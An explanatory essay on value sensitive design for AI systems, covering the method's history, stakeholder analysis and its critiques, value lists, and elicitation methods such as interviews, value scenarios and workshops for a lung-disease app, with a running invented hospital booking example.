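# Value sensitive design for AI systems: identifying stakeholder values and using AI to help

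## What value sensitive design is and how it is used for AI

Value sensitive design (VSD) is a method for building technology around what matters to the people it affects. A team using it identifies those people, finds out what they value, and uses the answers to guide technical choices throughout the project. Batya Friedman, a computer scientist, and Peter Kahn, a psychologist, developed the method with colleagues in the 1990s. Researchers have since used it on web browsers, medical implants, city-planning software and AI systems.

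### Origins

In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman and Hendry (2019) trace the method's roots to a 1992 paper in which Friedman and Kahn analysed human and machine agency and what each implies for responsible system design. The paper ended by calling for evidence about people's moral psychology, so the method mixed philosophy and fieldwork from early on. The name appeared in a 1996 article by Friedman. A year later she published an edited volume, *Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology*, whose opening chapters concern bias in computer systems and accountability, according to CSLI Publications' listing. In 1999 Friedman and Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where the three founded a Value Sensitive Design Lab.

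*Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* places value sensitive design in the context of the rapid computerisation of the 1990s. Engineers already judged systems by whether they were reliable, efficient, correct and easy to use, but a system could meet all these criteria and still be objectionable. Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (2006), borrow an example from the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen, who imagined software that catches fraudulent claims for unemployment benefit by asking applicants many personal questions and checking the answers for inconsistencies. People might reject such software as an intrusion even if it were very usable. They also give the real example of computerised medical records, whose designers often had insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses in mind but gave too little thought to patients' privacy.

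Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) recall in *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* that very little work before VSD had dealt explicitly with values in technical design, and that many people claimed it could not be done. Friedman co-wrote that passage, so it is the founders' view of their own field. The 2006 chapter gives more credit to related approaches, particularly participatory design, which builds democratic values into the way designers work. VSD widened the scope to all kinds of values, and to homes, schools and public life as well as workplaces.

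### The three investigations

A VSD project consists of conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. In the conceptual investigation, the team analyzes who the direct stakeholders are (people who use the system or its output), who the indirect stakeholders are (people the system affects without their using it), which values are at stake, and what each value means. These definitions matter because two teams could both report measuring trust in a system but have measured different things. Friedman and colleagues point to a US report on computer networks that used "trust" for systems that perform as expected, meaning that they are correct, secure and reliable. They define trust instead as a relation between people, in which someone is vulnerable to harm from others but believes they would not cause it.

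In empirical investigations, the team studies people and can use any social science method, including interviews, surveys, experiments, document collection and measurements of user behavior. The team wants to know how people understand a value in context, how they rank it against others, and whether what they say matches what they do.

Technical investigations examine the technology itself. A team can study which values an existing system supports or hinders, or build a new system to support values identified in the conceptual work. Both approaches assume that a technology's design makes some values easier to uphold than others. For example, an online calendar that displays everyone's appointments in detail makes accountability within an organisation easy and privacy hard, whatever its designers intended. The outcome still depends heavily on how people use the calendar.

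The founders intend teams to go back and forth between the investigations, and the early project on browser cookies shows why. (Cookies are small files that websites store on a visitor's computer.) Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and their colleagues began with the value of informed consent. Drawing on the ethics of research with human subjects, they broke it into five criteria:

- disclosure, meaning accurate information about likely benefits and harms;
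- comprehension of that information;
- voluntariness, or freedom from control and coercion;
- competence to consent;
- agreement, with a clear opportunity to say no and to withdraw later.

Then they used these criteria to evaluate two browsers, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, across five years of versions starting from 1995. The browsers had improved, but in 1999 they still did not explain what harm or benefit a given cookie might bring, and the default setting was still to accept every cookie, as in 1995.

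The team redesigned the Mozilla browser. A sidebar showed each cookie in colour as it arrived, and users could click to learn about the cookie and manage it. When the team evaluated the design during development, they found a problem that the five criteria did not cover. People tire of a browser that keeps asking for consent. They grow numb to the questions or start to accept or decline by rote, and their consent then means little. The team added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, to its definition of informed consent. If they had run each investigation only once, in a fixed order, the definition would have stayed wrong, and a browser that met it would have asked for consent so often that users ignored the requests.

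### Values, preferences and behaviour

The 2006 chapter by Friedman and colleagues defines a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life, including morning tea and a walk in the woods. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) adds a focus on ethics and morality to its working definition. A value in this sense is broader and more lasting than a preference, which ranks one available option over another in a particular situation. Behaviour is what a person does, which a computer can record.

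In an invented example, a hospital has a waiting list for outpatient appointments, and some patients cancel every day. When an appointment comes free, a tool picks a waiting patient and offers them the slot by text message. The patient can accept, refuse or ignore the offer, and the tool records the outcome. Patients who receive offers and the booking staff who oversee the tool are direct stakeholders. A patient the tool passes over is an indirect stakeholder, who never interacts with the tool but may wait longer because of it.

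Suppose the tool offers a patient an appointment at eight the next morning and she refuses. The refusal is behaviour, and the tool records nothing else. She would prefer an afternoon appointment next week, because she gets her disabled brother ready every morning and won't leave him to a stranger. That responsibility is a value. If her sister comes to stay for a month, her preference may change even though she still holds the same value. Another patient might refuse the same slot because no bus runs that early, and the tool would store an identical record.

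The VSD literature separates values from preferences less sharply than this suggests. The 2006 chapter counts a liking for certain colours in an interface among "personal values", and fifteen years later Friedman and colleagues still listed "preferences v. moral values" among the distinctions the field had to sort out. The distinction is still useful for design, because a team that learns only this patient's preference for afternoons will keep offering them after her mornings become free.

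### Two lists of values

A team that doesn't know where to begin can start from a list of values. Friedman and Kahn published a list of twelve in 2003, and the 2006 chapter added a thirteenth, courtesy.

| Value | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| Human welfare | People's physical, material and psychological well-being |
| Ownership and property | A right to possess, use, manage, profit from and bequeath a thing or a piece of information |
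| Privacy | A person's claim to determine which information about them can reach others |
| Freedom from bias | The absence of systematic unfairness to individuals or groups |
| Universal usability | Making everyone a successful user of information technology |
| Trust | Expectations between people who can show good will, feel vulnerable and experience betrayal |
| Autonomy | People's ability to decide, plan and act in ways they believe will serve their goals |
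| Informed consent | Voluntary agreement by competent people who understand what they are agreeing to |
| Accountability | The possibility of tracing an action to the person or institution responsible |
| Courtesy | Politeness and consideration |
| Identity | People's understanding of who they are over time |
| Calmness | A peaceful and composed state of mind |
| Environmental sustainability | Meeting present needs from ecosystems without compromising future generations |

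The list is a prompt for designers to consider values they might otherwise miss. Someone designing the hospital tool might not think of courtesy until they see it listed, and then wonder whether it is considerate to send a text message at six in the morning. Friedman and colleagues warn that the values overlap and that no list could be complete. They chose many of the values because they figure in the main traditions of moral philosophy about duties and consequences, and others because they bear on system design. They also report critics' concern that publishing a list elevates the values on it above others, and another team's proposal, after fieldwork with older Australians, to add freedom.

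Lists of values tend to become fixed as people use them. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) concerns system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a language model before the user types anything. For each of three topics that such prompts cover, participants chose up to five design values from a list of thirteen, explained their choices, and then rated all thirteen on five-point scales. Using the same list for everyone makes the answers comparable, but a participant who cares most about something outside the list can raise it only in the written explanation.

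The other list common in work on values and AI comes from psychology and serves a different purpose. In 1992 Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values that he expected to find across cultures: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. (Universalism here means concern for the welfare of all people and for nature.) In 2012 he and his colleagues refined the ten into nineteen, for example by separating concern for nature from tolerance of people who are different. Researchers measure these values by questionnaire. One common version gives short descriptions of people and asks respondents how much each person is like them. The answers produce a value profile, a set of scores for how much each value matters to someone relative to the others. Researchers can compare these profiles between individuals or countries. Schwartz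 also arranged the values in a circle, with values that tend to conflict, such as achievement and benevolence, on opposite sides.

The thirteen values help a team notice what a technology might affect, while the Schwartz values help a researcher measure what people care about in general. Neither list is a good substitute for the other. Informed consent is not a separate value on the Schwartz list, and the hospital could not learn from a high score for security whether a patient minds a text message that names her clinic.

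### How researchers apply the method to AI

To study how researchers apply the method to AI, Cociancig and Heuer (2026), in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, searched Scopus, a large database of peer-reviewed research, for abstracts containing the phrase "value sensitive design". The search, last updated in January 2025, returned 474 studies from 2000 to 2024. They kept the 37 that carried out at least one of the three investigations, did so on an AI system, and did not modify the method its founders had described. They excluded 155 publications because these used the phrase but carried out none of the investigations. "AI" covers a wide range of technologies in this collection, including recommender systems, chatbots, automated vehicles, drones, missiles and augmented reality.

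Of the 37 studies, 34 include a conceptual investigation, 21 include all three kinds, and one reports repeating any phase of the design. Cociancig and Heuer later write that almost all the studies combine the three kinds, but 21 is only a little over half. They also describe several teams refining prototypes after feedback, so they presumably counted only explicit returns to an earlier phase as repetition, and a team may go back without writing about it. Still, an earlier review they cite, which covered 17 projects on other technologies, found just four that reported any repetition. Repeating a phase, which rescued the browser project, seems to be the step that researchers most often skip, or at least leave out of their papers.

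Many studies also report a "stakeholder analysis", but few explain how they performed it. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) notes that value sensitive design leaves the researcher to decide which stakeholders take priority. If two competent teams studied the hospital tool, one might include the relatives who drive patients to appointments and the other might not, and readers of their papers might be unable to tell why.

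Most teams find their first set of values in published literature and then check it with people through interviews, workshops or focus groups. This is a reasonable way to start. *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026) is clear about the purpose of this reading. The researchers first worked out on paper which values AI design tools might affect, both for the people who use the tools and for those affected by the resulting designs. They used this to draw up a first value list for pilot participants and a set of tensions to probe in interviews, and treated none of it as data. The danger is that researchers let their reading determine their findings. In Cociancig and Heuer's collection, autonomy comes up in 17 studies and privacy in 15, while universal usability, which is on the founders' list, comes up in none. Some of the chatbots or digital health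 tools among the 37 were probably difficult for somebody to use, so it's more likely that researchers regard usability as somebody else's subject.

Cociancig and Heuer also found that teams proceed in much the same way whether they are studying a military drone or a language tool. The review's selection criteria partly explain this similarity, because they excluded studies that extend or modify VSD, where adaptations to machine learning would be likely to appear. Only one of the 37 studies mentions generative AI, but the two 2026 studies of design tools and system prompts suggest that this gap is closing.

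Their recommendations mostly aim to make the work visible and repeatable. They suggest starting with the conceptual investigation and returning to it, and identifying stakeholders with an established procedure, such as a structured workshop or stakeholder tokens (a toolkit made for the purpose). They also suggest drawing up value lists for particular fields, such as healthcare or news, instead of a single general list. They recommend checking the step from values to technical requirements by comparing the design with existing systems or by showing people mock-ups. They also recommend that researchers count themselves among the stakeholders and write down their own values before they begin, since researchers often choose which values a study examines.

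Two outlines show how a team might use value sensitive design. For an automated vehicle, the team starts from a philosophical theory of meaningful human control, which requires the vehicle to respond to relevant human reasons and its actions to be traceable to a human being. The team reviews the literature, uses the tokens to identify stakeholders, and looks for further values in public discourse and policy debates. It then tests mock-ups of features such as a driver override. For a psychotherapy chatbot, the team adopts no theory. It identifies stakeholders in an internal workshop, interviews users, holds focus groups with psychotherapists, and compares its prototype with an existing chatbot. In both projects, the team repeats the cycle.

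These plans have not been carried out, so it is unknown whether following them would lead to a better vehicle or chatbot. It is also unknown whether VSD leads to better technology more generally. Friedman and colleagues listed evaluation among the field's open problems and asked for a collection of failed projects as well as successful ones, because collections of design case studies typically include only successes.

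### Asking people and inferring from data

The two outlines differ in where the values come from. The chatbot team asks people what they value, while the vehicle team reads what people have already said in public, which Cociancig and Heuer suggest because new fieldwork is expensive. Value elicitation means finding out what people value by asking them or working with them. Value inference means estimating it from text, decisions or behaviour that people produced for some other purpose. VSD has allowed for both from the start, since its founders counted interviews, documents and measurements of user behaviour as empirical material.

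Interviews and workshops take time, so samples are small, and Friedman and colleagues caution that people cannot directly reflect on some of their ideas about privacy or trust. Inferring values from behavioral data can cover far more people at little extra cost, which is the most obvious appeal of using AI, but the data depend on the circumstances that produced them. For example, a browser's cookie records from 1999 would have shown repeated acceptances from people who had never been asked. In a poll the following year, 88 percent of users said that they wanted websites to get their consent.

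The hospital could interview 40 waiting patients about what matters to them, or it could run a model over two years of accepted and refused offers (both figures are invented). Interviews would give the hospital as much detail as each patient could put into words, but from only 40 people. The records would cover every patient who received an offer in those two years, but they would not include patients' reasons for accepting or refusing, or any information about patients the tool never picked.

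## Deciding whose values count

If the team interviewed only people who had received an offer, it would learn no more about the patients the tool never picked than it could from the hospital's records. A team therefore has to decide whose values to look for before it collects any data. VSD researchers call this step stakeholder analysis. In their 2017 survey of methods, Friedman and colleagues ask the team to identify the groups the technology might reasonably affect and to give a reason for including each one. They add that the reasons for leaving a group out can matter just as much.

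### Drawing up the list

The team usually starts by listing every stakeholder it can think of, then checks the list with people outside the team and revises it. The list contains roles, such as "booking clerk", because one person can hold several roles with different interests. Friedman and colleagues give an example from UrbanSim, a computer simulation for planning land use and transport. A planner who uses it to compare transport plans is a direct stakeholder. If she lives in the area, she is also an indirect stakeholder, because the city will carry out one of those plans around her home. Similarly, a booking clerk at the hospital may be on the waiting list herself. As a clerk she wants the tool to fill slots quickly, and as a patient she may want to know why it passed her over.

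Next, the team separates direct from indirect stakeholders. Direct stakeholders are usually easy to find, but indirect ones take more thought because a system's effects can extend well beyond its users. When one group of researchers designed a phone app for bus passengers, they identified bus drivers, who had no need to use the app, as key indirect stakeholders. Another group, studying apps that let parents monitor their teenagers, asked participants to imagine first being a parent who uses the app, and then being the parent of a teenager whose friend's parent uses it.

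Some roles are hard to classify, and working out where they belong tends to improve the analysis. Hospital clinicians don't use the tool themselves, but they work from the clinic list it fills. That list is the tool's output, so a doctor who sees a patient booked the day before is probably a direct stakeholder. Considering the doctor's role also leads the team to notice that this patient's test results may not be ready. "Carer" covers two roles. One is a person who helps a patient attend, such as a daughter who drives her father to the clinic. The other is a patient who looks after someone at home, such as the woman who refuses early slots because of her disabled brother. In that case, the brother belongs on the stakeholder list too.

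The team also has to add people whom the system excludes. Patients who have no mobile phone, or whose number is out of date, never receive an offer. The records don't distinguish them from patients who haven't had an offer yet but may get one next week. If booking staff used to fill cancelled slots by phoning patients, the tool may have made things worse for those who have only a landline.

For each group, the team then writes down the likely benefits and harms, and decides whom to involve. Friedman and colleagues suggest naming as many indirect groups as possible before giving priority to those the technology affects strongly, especially where a moral issue is involved, and to large groups it affects somewhat. An invented record for the hospital might look like this:

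| Role | Relation to the tool | Likely benefit or harm | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking staff | Direct | Fewer phone calls, but complaints about choices they did not make | Include: they oversee the tool every day |
| Clinicians | Direct, through the clinic list | Fewer empty slots, but some patients arrive without test results | Include a few: the effect is moderate |
| Patients offered a slot | Direct | An earlier appointment, but pressure to answer quickly | Include: the tool exists for them |
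| Patients passed over | Indirect | Possibly a longer wait, without knowing why | Include: they cannot object to a choice they never see |
| Carers | Indirect, or direct if they answer the messages | Work and transport to rearrange at a day's notice | Include: a patient often cannot accept without them |
| People a text message cannot reach | Indirect and excluded from offers | No chance of an earlier slot | Include, by letter or through an advocate: the harm is serious and lasting |
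| Patients' employers | Indirect | Staff absent at short notice | Leave out: the effect on each employer is small |

The last row is worth keeping even though the team decided not to involve employers, because it lets readers who disagree see the team's reason and challenge it.

Members of a group may not be able to speak freely even when the group is formally included. For example, a booking clerk may not want to criticise the tool in front of the manager who bought it. Friedman and colleagues recommend giving people with little power a way to contribute with as little risk to themselves as possible. For people who cannot take part, they recommend representatives from the same group or, failing that, advocates.

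Designers also have their own values. The UrbanSim team leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project was committed to treating environmental and economic concerns even-handedly. The team scheduled regular design reviews to keep its sympathies from overriding that commitment.

### Stakeholder tokens

Designers who list stakeholders by themselves can include only the people they think of. *Stakeholder Tokens* (Yoo, 2018) proposes a workshop method in which other people help make the list.

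The researchers begin with a broad list of stakeholders and use it to choose whom to invite. Each participant then writes a label for every stakeholder they can think of, while a facilitator asks who else would care about the issue and who is missing. The participants stick the labels on small objects called tokens. Yoo used wooden dolls about six centimetres tall, plain enough not to suggest a particular gender, race or age. Participants arrange the tokens on a large sheet of paper and draw the relationships between them. They may also act out a short scene.

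Yoo tried the method in 2016 with 27 people in Washington State, where doctors may legally prescribe a lethal dose of medication for terminally ill patients to take if they choose. Fifteen participants worked for medical institutions, and twelve volunteered with organisations that counsel people at the end of life. Each participant named between 8 and 17 stakeholders. Yoo sorted the 341 labels into 21 broad categories, some with subcategories. "Physician", for example, included the prescribing doctor, the doctor who gives a second opinion, and several others. Participants also named easily overlooked groups, such as morticians, medical examiners and the military. They tended to place the most important stakeholders in the middle of the sheet and others near the edge, and Yoo observes that this differs from the distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders.

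The study has no comparison group that made lists without tokens, so 27 well-informed people might have named the morticians anyway once somebody asked who was missing. Patients, families and opponents of the practice did not take part. Yoo planned to approach them later because she considered some of them more vulnerable and others adversarial. In this first study, they could be represented only by tokens that other people had labelled. She also acknowledges that the method does not fully answer whose values a team should take into account, or why.

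### The objection that everyone is a stakeholder

Indirect stakeholders are hard to identify because it is hard to say where a system's effects stop. If the hospital fills more of its cancelled slots, it may run fewer evening clinics, which would change its cleaners' hours and perhaps the income of the café across the road. Critics within the field have pointed out that, in theory, every person on Earth could be an indirect stakeholder of something. If so, researchers decide who gets a say by intuition, because the definition doesn't settle it.

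VSD researchers responded by limiting the people a team must consider to key stakeholders, those "who are or will be significantly implicated by the technology". This rule excludes the café, but it doesn't set a threshold for significance. Suppose that 300 of the hospital's 4,000 waiting patients have no working mobile number and lose any chance of an earlier slot, while the other 3,700 wait a few days less on average (all invented figures). Both effects are arguably significant, and the rule provides no way to rank them.

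In *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, Ajmani and colleagues examine the concept of a stakeholder by following it to its logical consequences in imagined cases. The cases involve software that estimates how likely a convicted defendant is to offend again, which judges use in sentencing. The researchers take two premises from VSD: a person is a stakeholder if and only if they interact with the software or it affects them, and a design team should value a person's perspective if and only if that person is a stakeholder. They then keep the software the same and change the person.

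The premises lead to a sensible conclusion about judges, who use the software and whom the team should consult. Ajmani and colleagues then consider the owner of a for-profit prison. If the software overestimates the risk of reoffending, judges may send more people to prison and he will earn more. The software therefore affects him, which makes him a stakeholder whose perspective the team should value. The researchers regard this conclusion as absurd. The "significantly implicated" rule doesn't exclude him, because the effect on his income could be large.

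Another case tests whether the definition leaves out people it should include. A legislator will never use the software, and it may not affect her much. Someone could reply that it affects her voters and so her chances of re-election. To rule out such replies, the researchers invent a "divine alien legislator", legitimately elected by the people of Earth but living light years away, where no system on Earth can affect it. Many people would think that a design team should listen to an elected lawmaker about software for the courts. The VSD definition can't explain why, because it counts only those who interact with a system or are affected by it.

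The prison owner seems to me the weaker of the two cases.

Listing the prison owner makes a team record the useful fact that he profits when the software is wrong, and it doesn't oblige anyone to do as he wishes. The founders' procedure also lets a team leave a group out if it gives a reason, so the second premise is stricter than VSD. Ajmani and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They don't expect designers to invite the prison owner, but they object that the concept gives designers no grounds for refusing him. They are right, because VSD requires a reason but has no standard for which reasons are good.

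They try two repairs. The first comes from research on organisations and counts only legitimate stakeholders, meaning people to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation. They conclude that this excludes the prison owner and includes the alien legislator. But including the legislator doesn't follow from the definition as they state it. Winning an election gives the legislator authority over the software, which is different from being owed an obligation by it. The definition could also include the prison owner, since a prison company that paid for the software would have a contract.

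The second repair keeps the broad definition and adds a principle for ranking people. It draws on critical race theory, a body of scholarship on how laws and institutions sustain racial inequality, and gives priority to people whom society has marginalised. If a previously convicted person from a racial minority and the prison owner disagree, the convicted person's perspective comes first. This repair is probably more useful to a working team because its principle is explicit. If the hospital decided to put patients without phones first, a doctor who would rather rank patients by medical urgency would know which principle to dispute.

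### What a language model adds

A team can also get a list of stakeholders from a language model in seconds. *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks* (2025) compares ChatGPT's lists for a NASA mission with a reference list of the correct stakeholders. ChatGPT named NASA's administration and the mission operations team in every attempt, but the crew and the regulatory committees only about half the time. It never named environmental factors or external systems, although the prompt explicitly allowed engineered systems and environmental factors as stakeholders. It also tended to be too specific, for instance listing a particular laboratory where the reference list had mission operations as a whole.

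Engineers and VSD do not count quite the same people as stakeholders, and models have changed a great deal since early 2025, so these rates may not hold for a hospital today. It still matters whether a model omits a group sometimes or always. If a model names a group half the time and attempts are independent, three attempts would name it at least once in about 88 percent of cases. Repeating the request would not reveal a group that the model never names, so the team needs another source, such as a stakeholder token workshop or a clerk who remembers which patients she used to phone.

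Besides listing stakeholders, the team has to work out which values and harms are at stake. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues studied 18 designers who used AI for a related task. Each designer had 20 minutes to invent an AI product that would help designers three years in the future. They chose one value from a list of ten, worked with AI tools they already knew, such as ChatGPT, and sketched a concept while thinking aloud. A 45-minute interview followed. The researchers say this was not a VSD process, because the designers did not map stakeholders or weigh competing values.

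Explaining a value to the tool helped some designers work out what they meant by it. One began with "creativity" and, after rewording the prompt several times, realised they meant the ability to connect distant ideas in unexpected ways. But 16 of the 18 designers struggled to turn their value into something concrete. They found it easier to recognise a possible harm than to describe what success would look like. One designer felt that the tool's suggestions for giving users control offered only "the appearance of choice without real agency", but couldn't explain exactly why.

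In that case, the AI made a suggestion and the designer noticed the harm. The designers were also inventing products for other designers, so they could draw on their own experience. A hospital manager may not notice as readily the problems a model's suggestions would cause for a patient who has no phone.

The study also found signs that the tools narrowed the designers' thinking. In 13 of the 18 sessions, designers accepted early suggestions because they sounded technically expert and seemed to fit the chosen value. One designer later realised that they had not explored the alternatives properly. Many of the sketches built around efficiency looked alike, with automated workflows and AI that prioritised tasks. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues think that AI tools also help explain why most designers chose efficiency. That is less certain, because the designers chose their value before they used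 the tools in the session, and one chose efficiency because of tight deadlines and badly allocated resources at work.

The study had no group that worked without AI, so it is hard to separate the tools' effect from that of a 20-minute limit. The restriction to one value probably had an effect too. One designer's concept for sustainability would need continuous data collection and retraining, but the sketch left out the computing this would take. Another's concept for autonomy checked design decisions automatically and included no way for a person to override the checks.

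Designers who made themselves pause before accepting a suggestion reported finding problems they had missed at first. The hospital team could build in such a pause by writing its own list before consulting a model, then looking for a reason to include or reject each group the model adds.

A model will also describe what those groups want if the team asks. One designer in the study asked an AI tool what problems designers face, and said afterwards that they didn't know where the answer had come from and hadn't really questioned it. The hospital could get an equally fluent answer about patients who have no phone, but it would have to contact some of them to find out whether it was right.

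## Asking stakeholders what they value

Once the hospital team has decided whom to contact, it needs a better question than "What are your values?", because few people have an answer ready. Most VSD methods therefore give people something concrete to judge, such as a feature, a story or a rough model, and the researcher infers the value behind their judgement.

### Interviews

In a value-oriented semi-structured interview, the researcher prepares questions but also follows up on unexpected answers. Friedman and colleagues suggest asking whether it is all right or not all right for a technology to have a certain feature, and then asking why. In their hypothetical example, an older person dislikes a video system that lets relatives check on her. Asked why, she says she is happy for her family to know that she has visitors, because then they don't worry about her being alone, but she doesn't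 want them to know who the visitors are. Asked why again, she says she might have a new friend, and that's not their business. Her first answer shows a tension between her wish to reassure her family and her wish to control what they find out. Her second shows that she cares about privacy. If the interviewer had stopped at "I don't like it", the designers might have scrapped the system, when hiding the visitors' identities could have been enough.

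For the hospital tool, an interviewer could ask a patient:

- "After you refuse two early appointments, the tool stops offering them. Is that all right or not all right? Why?"
- "Some patients think a free slot should go to whoever has waited longest. Others think it should go to whoever is most unwell. Is your view closer to one of these? Why?"
- "Tell me about the last time you had to turn down an appointment. What would you have had to arrange or give up?"
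- "Would you mind if the text message said only that the hospital had a free slot? What if it named the clinic? What if it named your condition?"

The question about who should get the slot is meant to bring out a value tension. It attributes both positions to other patients, so neither sounds like the wrong answer. The question about turning down an appointment doesn't mention values, but the woman who looks after her brother would probably answer it by talking about him. The question about the text message changes one thing by degrees to find the point where a patient starts to object. Friedman and colleagues call this technique "scalable information dimensions". One team used it to ask how comfortable people were with searches of public records by state, by city, and so on down to a person's full name.

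Interviews suit sensitive subjects and people who might not speak freely in a group, such as a booking clerk whose manager bought the tool. They are slow, though, and participants don't hear each other's views. Researchers also have to sort the answers into categories, and some teams now use a language model for part of this work.

### Stories, drawings and cards

People can't say much from experience about a tool that is new or doesn't exist yet. A value scenario is a short story about the technology in use, including its effects on indirect stakeholders and what happens once many people have adopted it. In one that Friedman and colleagues reprint, a father secretly installs an app that lets him read his teenage son's messages and listen through the son's phone, after a coworker tells him that parents who don't do this are negligent. He learns things about his son's best friend that the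 friend's parents probably don't know, and wonders whether he is spying on that boy too. Then his son catches him, and their relationship never fully recovers. The researchers wrote roughly 20 such stories to explore the subject before designing their study of parents and teenagers.

Stakeholders can write the stories too. Another team asked homeless young people to write a story about how a mobile phone could help keep someone in their situation safe. One man wrote about recording police officers who harass him. A woman wrote that holding a phone to her ear while hitchhiking makes a "weirdo" less likely to pick her up, even if the phone is broken. Another man doubted that phones keep people safe, because someone who calls the police about a crime might get beaten up for it later. A designer could learn from his answer that calling for help could be dangerous for him.

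A hospital facilitator might read stakeholders an invented scenario set two years from now, when the tool fills nearly every cancelled appointment. Mr Hall, who is 78 and has only a landline, has been waiting for five months. His neighbour joined the same list after him and has already seen the doctor. The facilitator then asks what the hospital should do, and why. Because whoever writes the scenario also chooses the problem, several scenarios are better than one.

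In a value sketch, people draw instead of answering in words. One team asked web users to draw a secure connection. One user drew information encrypted as it crossed the network, while another drew a box around a particular place on the web. Both could say that they enter their card number only on secure sites and mean different things. The hospital could ask patients to draw what happens between someone's cancellation and the text message. If a patient draws a clerk choosing names from a list, the team knows that she is judging the tool as though a person had made the choice. Sketches suit questions about how people think a system works, and they suit people who find their ideas hard to put into words.

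The 32 Envisioning Cards prompt a group to consider stakeholders, time, values and the effects of widespread use. Each has a picture and a title on one side and a short activity on the other. They are most useful when people already have a design and need a reason to look at it again. In one project, homeless young people, service providers and police officers built paper models of a phone meant to keep homeless young people safe. The researchers then gave them a card or one of the stories described above and asked them to change the design if needed.

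A team that already has several possible designs can show people mock-ups of them. Researchers working on the security of implanted heart devices showed patients a bracelet with a password printed on it, a tattoo of the password, and a tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light. They kept the mock-ups rough so that patients would see the designs as unfinished and open to change. A patient who has never thought about the security of her pacemaker can still say at once whether she would accept a tattoo. The team can then use any strong objections in value dams and flows, a procedure for choosing between designs.

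### The lung-disease workshops

Workshops bring several stakeholders together so that they can react to one another. For example, *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values* (Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops about an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung disease in which symptoms sometimes worsen suddenly. The app uses a questionnaire and measurements of blood oxygen, lung function and temperature to estimate the risk of a flare-up. It then gives advice, ranging from breathing techniques to contacting a health professional immediately. Sending patients to the doctor too readily adds to the pressure on the health service, but sending them too late may harm them.

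Ziegfeld and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO began with a focus group of a general practitioner, a GP's assistant, a pharmacist and two patients. They used the group's responses to write three scenarios about responsibility, its main concern. They tried the scenarios in a two-hour pilot workshop with three colleagues from their institute. For each scenario, participants spent five minutes writing down how the app should behave and why before sharing their notes, which kept the most confident speaker from steering the discussion.

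Participants argued about whether the app should send a smoker to the doctor more often than a non-smoker who looks after himself but might also like to see a doctor, perhaps for social support. One participant thought that people who feel judged would hide their smoking, and that they have a right to keep it private. Another replied that an app that ignored smoking would treat the symptoms but not the cause. From the transcripts and notes, the researchers derived ten values: trustworthiness, patient autonomy, patient well-being, sustainable healthcare, responsibility, pressure on healthcare, privacy, transparency, fairness and tradition. They carried autonomy, well-being and pressure on healthcare into the next stage.

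"Autonomy" is too vague to program. In journalism it might mean freedom of speech, but in healthcare it more likely means a patient's say in choosing between treatments. The researchers used published literature to break each value down into "contributors", measurable factors that help or hinder it. For autonomy these included the possibility of making decisions, knowledge of the illness and its treatment, social support, and therapy adherence (how closely a patient follows the prescribed treatment). They gave each contributor a scale with five labelled levels.

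Three new participants then spent two and a half hours linking these levels to the app's advice. They were a pharmacist, a children's nurse, and a rehabilitation doctor who has COPD. Each chose the contributors that seemed most relevant, and the group agreed on three. They placed these along an arrow on a game board, with the gaps showing how much more one mattered than another. They then put coloured poker chips on each level of each scale: green for care at home without medication, yellow for taking medication at home, and red for contacting a professional that day. A level could hold more than one colour if more than one kind of advice was acceptable.

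The participants then considered combinations of levels. In an earlier pilot, people said that moderate pain normally calls for medication, but that a patient who hardly follows the treatment should see a doctor, who could explain why the medication matters and find out what is stopping them. This process turns a commitment to autonomy into a rule about which advice the app may give at each level. The hospital could do the same by asking how many hours' notice patients need, or how many offers they can refuse before the tool treats them differently.

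The adherence scale also shows how a value's meaning can change when it is broken into contributors. A well-informed patient who decides against a drug because of its side effects is having her say about her treatment, but she scores badly on adherence, which the method counts as part of autonomy. It is hard to call her less autonomous, even if sending her to a doctor might still be good advice. A team that takes its contributors from the literature should therefore ask patients whether, together, they still match the value the patients had in mind.

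When two contributors pointed to different advice, participants wanted the app to give the more cautious advice. They also refused to let a shortage of staff affect what the app recommends. Both decisions would tend to send more people to the doctor, although pressure on healthcare was one of the three values under discussion. In the earlier workshop, someone had objected to sending a patient to the doctor "for every cough". Neither workshop included anybody responsible for running or funding a health service, and with three people in each, one different participant could have changed the rule about cautious advice.

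Ziegfeld and colleagues report several practical lessons. Participants found it hard to name values and told personal stories instead. The facilitator translated these into value terms and checked them with the participants where possible. Blank cards were essential. The prepared set included pain but not shortness of breath, which participants considered more relevant to COPD. They added it and made it one of their final three. Facilitators should also record unspoken assumptions. The group gave little weight to shortages partly because these are uncommon in COPD care, and one participant said the answer would be entirely different for cancer, where medicines run short more often.

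They also warn against reading the final three factors as a ranking of what matters, because the group left out some factors only to avoid discussing similar ones. Their account is inconsistent about which factors made the final three. In one place they list lifestyle among them, and in another they say the group excluded it because it overlapped with adherence.

The researchers consider the method effective, and participants generally found the sessions easy to follow. This is good evidence that a team can run such workshops and reach definite decisions. Nobody has yet built the resulting rules into the app, and the researchers say they still don't know how best to turn the discussions into numbers or combine the views of groups that disagree.

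### Ready lists and open questions

The colleagues in the pilot workshop had a printed list of common healthcare values, which they said sometimes helped them put their thoughts into words. Friedman and colleagues note that a list can also help to justify discussing values at all in organisations that don't normally do so. For example, a hospital manager who would dismiss a general conversation about ethics may find it harder to dismiss a printed list that includes "privacy" and "informed consent".

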